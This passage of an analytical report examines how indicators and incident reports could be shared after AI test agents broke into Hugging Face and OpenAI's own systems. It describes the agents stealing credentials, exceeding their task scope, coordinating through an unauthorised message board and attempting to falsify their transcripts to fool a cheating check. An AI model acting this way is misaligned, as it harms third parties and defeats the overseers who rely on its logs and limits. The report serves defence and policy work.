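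Stolen credentials were more useful, because issuers can search for uses of them and can cancel credentials such as API keys. But a working credential, unlike a hash, is dangerous to publish. HiddenLayer reported the ones it found to the affected party and left them out of its post.

Hugging Face also held back most indicators from its public account. Its interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, removes or generalises them but shows the techniques as observed. The techniques are probably more useful to other defenders than the indicators. Elastic recommends watching for outcomes an intruder needs regardless of its tools: a data-processing program that suddenly opens a command shell, the collection of credentials, their use from an unfamiliar place, and a new program that contacts an unusual destination.

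Elastic sells a product and demonstrated part of it on mock data based on public descriptions, so it has not shown that its rules would have caught the real agents. But its advice to watch credentials and the accounts that machines use matches that of the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which finds the speed and autonomy new but the techniques familiar.

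### Behaviour that marks an agent

Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, drawing on what Hugging Face's responders saw. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded. They followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands, took routes that no human would bother with, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches included names from the benchmark, which revealed what they were looking for.

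HiddenLayer saw the same wasted effort in the files. The agents attacked six copies of the same program within six minutes and got the same result each time. They wrote code for one login process at least three times and guessed at file names that a single directory listing would have shown. HiddenLayer could not tell whether the cause was poor memory, resets or many agents working at once. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, which probably explains much of the duplication.

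If so, repetition may indicate hundreds of loosely coordinated agents more than AI in general. One agent with a good memory would repeat itself less, and a human team with bad scripts might repeat itself a lot. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) adds another sign, long explanatory comments in the attacker's code, and calls such traces increasingly reliable. But honest programmers now also use AI to write code, so their code may contain the same kind of comments.

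Elastic treats these signs as context and advises against blocking anything based on them alone. They can still change the response, because a defender who suspects an agent should expect it to try many routes at once and has a reason to contact AI companies, which may have records of what it did.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model the system used. The tools provided little evidence about the attacker. HiddenLayer found both properly built encryption and a crude eight-line credential stealer from the same day, and warns against judging an attacker's ability from such samples.

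OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. The staff still saw no connection to Hugging Face.

The link between the two companies' investigations emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after an intruder took them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives much the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

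Credentials, an account name and a hostname are ordinary indicators. Two companies learned from them that they were investigating the same incident, though the indicators did not block the attack. Comparing them earlier might have limited the damage, because agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. If Hugging Face already had the hostname when it disclosed the breach, a private message to the large AI companies could have been enough for that comparison.

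OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents using the package service as an improvised message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents built a new message board and reached the internet again. Unauthorised messages between agents would be a good warning sign for any company that runs many agents, but usually only that company can see the messages.

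OpenAI's records were much more detailed than anything a victim could collect. Wijk and colleagues worked with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. The transcripts show why agents joined the attack, even though many recognised that it was outside their task. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had linked the agents to Hugging Face.

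Even these logs need checking. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

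### Harm without an intrusion

A biased decision or bad advice from an AI system involves no stolen credential or attacker's server. But other organisations that use the same model may have the same problem, and sometimes they can look for it.

Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an entry from the AI Vulnerability Database, an open collection of flaws in AI systems. The entry describes a small model on Hugging Face that classifies text as positive or negative. Its classification of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depends on the country named. The entry gives the model's exact name, so another organisation can check whether it uses the model and then test the sentence with different countries.

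This is more like a notice about a software flaw than an indicator of compromise. A match shows that the organisation has the flawed model, but not that the flaw has hurt anyone. To find out, the organisation would have to compare its stored results, such as the model's ratings of similar reviews of films from different countries.

Models that run on a provider's servers are harder to check, because the provider may change them without changing the name, and each customer adds its own instructions and documents. Their answers to the same question also vary. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one in 50 answers to a certain question, another company that asks it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the answers are independent, the company would have to ask 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing the bad advice. A useful warning would therefore include the model's version,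 the question, the customer's instructions and how often the failure occurred.

Some harms can't be detected from any single record. A rejected loan application looks the same whether or not the model is biased, so a bank can detect the bias only by comparing many applicants. A second bank could use the same method of comparison, but it would need its own records of who applied and what the model decided. Advice that harmed someone because of their particular circumstances is even harder to look for. Another organisation could read an account of what happened and search for similar conversations, but it would have to judge which ones are similar enough to matter.

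## What can AI incident databases and reporting schemes take from this practice?

Several databases already collect accounts of harm involving AI systems. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, had sorted 5,499 reports, most of them news articles, into 1,366 incidents by March 2026. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of one of these incidents, in which a British traffic camera misread the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and officials fined an unrelated person.

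An entry like this describes what happened and who was harmed, whereas an indicator of compromise is something for software to match, often for only a short time. The entry is worth keeping for years because people use the collection to see which failures recur, but it contains almost nothing a security team could load into a firewall.

An incident report could still help other organisations find the same problem if it included a way to check for it. Another council with the same kind of camera couldn't search for the pedestrian's shirt, but it could go through its fines for photographs that show no vehicle. Database operators could ask for a check like this with every entry, along with the product and version it applies to. When the manufacturer fixes the camera's software, the operators can let the check expire and keep the account of what happened.

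The AI Incident Database already has optional fields for technical details, but contributors have filled them in unevenly. A journalist who writes about a wrongful fine, for example, seldom knows which version of the plate-reading software was used. Even trained analysts mostly leave the context fields in STIX empty, so adding more optional fields would probably achieve little. It might help more to make one question compulsory and have an editor ask the manufacturer when the answer is missing.

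### When nobody attacked

Incident databases could also copy too much from security. *When it comes to AI incidents* warns against forcing security methods on people outside security, since many AI incidents have no attacker. It compares them to a leaf of lettuce, which can kill someone even if nobody attacked the food supply. But the article also warns that the security community may not adopt the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, because it lacks the information that security teams need. The standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on that framework.

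The article's main example is a facial recognition system. If the system fails to recognise some people's faces as human, a report should say who is harmed and how. If burglars can change their faces so that a security camera using the system doesn't see them, it matters how easy the trick is, how many burglars know it, and which other cameras share the same parts. These facts determine how much to publish. Defenders lose little by publicising a weakness that attackers already know, but if few people know it, they may do better to keep quiet until there is a fix. Questions about these facts are no use to someone reporting the first problem, and a form full of them could bury the details of who was harmed and how.

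The article's solution is a common core of fields with an extension for security incidents. Everyone would report the basic facts and the harm, and only people reporting a security incident would have to classify the vulnerability and describe the attack. Alternatively, a database could flag security incidents and handle them in a separate but compatible process. Either way, it has to be possible to reclassify a report from one kind to the other, because the first person to report a strange failure often can't tell whether somebody caused it deliberately.

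This is a good answer for most incidents, but the article divides them into accidents and incidents caused by an attacker, and the Hugging Face intrusion fits neither group well. No person set out to attack the company, but its investigators needed the same indicators as they would have for a human intruder. The extension would work better if it depended on what happened to a computer system, such as unauthorised access, rather than on whether anyone meant harm.

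### Getting a report to the right people

A hash is useful because it reaches many organisations at once, while a report about an AI flaw usually reaches only one. A prompt that gets around one company's safeguards will often work on other companies' models, but a researcher who finds it has to report it to each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many people instead post their findings on social media.

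Their system, FLARE-AI, replaces these forms with one. The reporter answers six required questions and can go on to fill in as many as 30 fields, but sees only those that fit the case. Reporters don't have to decide first whether the problem is a "vulnerability" or an "incident". The system then suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. The first step includes a question about suspected child sexual abuse material. In such cases, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the authorities instead, because possessing or sending the material can itself be a crime.

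FLARE-AI produces each report in JSON-LD, a format that links the report's fields to shared definitions so that different databases interpret them the same way. A database can file such a report automatically, but a firewall can't act on it as it can on a STIX indicator. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Routing reports to organisations is the most valuable part of the system, so its usefulness depends on how many more sign up.

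MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in 2024, is closer to an ISAC. Organisations send MITRE accounts of attacks on AI systems and other failures, and MITRE removes the names and shares the data with a trusted group. A company may tell such a group things it would not put in a public database, but outsiders learn less from this kind of sharing.

The most ambitious scheme is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which was still a draft when its backers published it in August 2026. The four compare as follows:

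| Scheme | What people report | Who receives it | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI | The public | None | None, since entries are public |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Attacks on AI systems and other failures | MITRE and a trusted group | None | Names removed |
| FLARE-AI | Flaws and incidents in general-purpose AI | Organisations the reporter chooses | None | Depends on the recipient |
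| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential data, some near misses | Affected organisations, SAFE and later the public | Four business days for the first report to SAFE | Confidential at first |

### What SAFE would require

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia launched in July 2026. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft.

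Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft under which members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that members must report an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly be reportable.

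Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and they would report on their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

These deadlines, though short for incident reports, are slow for sharing indicators. On Sunday 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of its package service. If OpenAI had been a member and this had counted as a near miss, its report to SAFE would have been due on 9 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face. The report would also have been confidential, so it would not by itself have warned Hugging Face. To stop an intrusion in progress, members would need to exchange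 the account names and hostnames immediately and write the report later.

According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE plans to produce resources that other defenders can use directly, including detection rules, reusable tests, machine-readable policies and reference configurations. Detection rules are already common in threat intelligence, but reusable tests suit AI better because they can reveal a problem before any damage occurs. For example, a test might leave a stranger's login credentials where an agent will find them and record whether the agent uses them. Any company could run this test on its own agents, and it would still be useful if the prompt were reworded or the model changed.

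Near misses may be the best source of such tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be more valuable than breaches because nobody publishes a case in which an agent tests a boundary and fails. Krell also says that agent failures often leave "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". This is too pessimistic about intrusions, since OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through ordinary traces, but it better describes an agent that misuses access it already has.

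OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were behind the best-known incidents of this kind, were not members of the alliance in August 2026. They were still absent when it moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. They don't seem to object to cooperation in general, since Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists both as backers of Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates repairs to open-source software. In September, OpenAI also introduced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). Such self-reporting can be candid, but the company still decides what to include.

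After the move, the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. Without the two companies, SAFE might receive reports about their agents mainly from the victims, who know the least about why an agent acted as it did.

### The aviation model and its missing immunity

SAFE's backers say they are modelling it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others in aviation voluntarily report mistakes and close calls. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent works like a flight recorder, because it records everything the agent does. SAFE members would preserve these records, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials.

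This comparison draws on two different parts of aviation. NASA's system relies on voluntary written reports, while flight recorders matter mostly to accident investigators, who have legal powers and don't depend on voluntary cooperation. SAFE would ask for the investigators' level of evidence from companies that can leave at any time.

It would also offer them less protection than a pilot gets. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, an unsigned newsletter article, notes that NASA, not the regulator, holds pilots' reports and removes names before the reports enter the database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation can also avoid a penalty. The SAFE draft, by contrast, leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact. TinyFish concludes that if a company carefully preserves its agent's records, the lawyers of whoever sues it may end up using them.

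The objection is sound, but copying the aviation rules would only partly address it. They offer no protection for accidents or crimes, and they limit only what the regulator can do to a pilot, so an injured passenger can still sue. An equivalent rule for AI would help most with near misses, where there is usually no victim who could sue. A company whose agent had broken into someone else's computers could still be prosecuted or sued.

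Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Most of the threat intelligence they share describes attacks on them or their customers, and Vasan and colleagues found that practitioners worry about exposing private information even then. SAFE reports would often be much harder to volunteer, because they would describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else.

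### What the 2015 Act protects

American companies that share threat intelligence already have some legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes liability protection for companies that follow the Act's rules, as well as protections concerning disclosure, legal privilege and use by regulators. Under the U.S. Code, a state government generally may not use an indicator it receives this way to regulate a company's lawful activity, with an exception for rules aimed specifically at preventing or reducing cyber threats.

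The Act protects the sharing but not what the company did beforehand. If OpenAI sent Hugging Face a list of hostnames, the Act could protect it from a lawsuit over sending the list, but would not protect it from one over the intrusion.

Two definitions determine whether the Act covers a model that misbehaves without an attacker. Pillsbury's *"Cyber Threat Indicator," as defined by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* reproduces the first, which defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several things, including malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability and a method of defeating a security control. The second, in the U.S. Code (2020), defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that could lead to "an unauthorized effort" to harm a computer system or its data, for example by exposing the data, altering it or making it unavailable.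 Both definitions are now in a different section of the code.

Neither definition mentions a human attacker. An agent that uses stolen credentials to enter another company's computers has defeated a security control, so the credentials and the method probably count as indicators. Only some items on the list require malice, and defeating a security control does not, so they could count even if an agent trying to cheat on a test is not malicious. A lawyer could still argue that an "effort" needs a person behind it.

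The definitions fit other kinds of misbehaviour badly. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a model that unfairly rejects loan applicants does not threaten a computer system's security, so a report about it almost certainly falls outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that deletes a database it had permission to edit, because the deletion may not count as unauthorised. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, which may leave out some attempts to get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards.

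Even when an incident qualifies for the Act's protection, a full SAFE report on it might not. Investigators may need thousands of pages of an agent's reasoning to find out why it misbehaved, but most of those pages aren't necessary to identify the threat. A company that wanted the protection would therefore have a reason to share the hostnames and withhold the transcript.

The protection is also about to expire, on 11 December 2026 according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The Act's original ten years ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short extensions and lapses. At the start of November, the House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year renewal and the Senate version did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include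 limits on the cybersecurity agency CISA, which Paul accuses of having threatened free speech. In a letter to Congress, 35 business groups argued that AI makes the law more urgent because attackers can now exploit a weakness soon after its discovery.

Renewing the Act would not necessarily extend it to AI misbehaviour. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) describes an earlier House bill that would have renewed the Act for ten years with only minor changes concerning AI. One change would have clarified that the Act's sharing provisions do not rule out the use of AI.

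### Who would run the exchange

In January 2025 the US agency CISA published a playbook that encourages companies to voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and lists the details to include. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI security, or AI-ISAC. By February 2026 it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date, according to a CISA official quoted in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

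*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's ISAC, argues against creating a separate ISAC for AI. A bank that suffers an AI-assisted intrusion already belongs to a group of banks that attackers are likely to target in the same way, and another membership would take time. The best reason for a new ISAC is that it could bring in AI developers, who can revoke keys and search their own logs. But developers could also join the existing ISACs, which would probably be quicker.

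The government moved faster on software flaws. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group, announced in July, that connects AI developers with operators of essential services such as hospitals and energy networks. Both share vulnerabilities that AI systems have found, so that they don't duplicate work. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages the group, called Gold Eagle, which was already receiving reports and deciding which flaws to patch first. At the end of July the administration had not said what confidentiality rules would apply, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

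Gold Eagle is suited to reporting flaws that a programmer can fix. It is a poor place to report an agent that found a valid password and used it without permission because, as Krell says of such cases, there is no patch to issue. The government could extend it to incidents, since its participants include the right companies.

All these arrangements rely mainly on companies volunteering information. Some reporting is mandatory, but GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds large gaps in the mandatory regimes. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

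GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It also recommends trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It would require developers to keep specified records and agents to be easier to trace to whoever runs them, and both changes would make shared indicators more useful. With easier tracing, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents had broken in.
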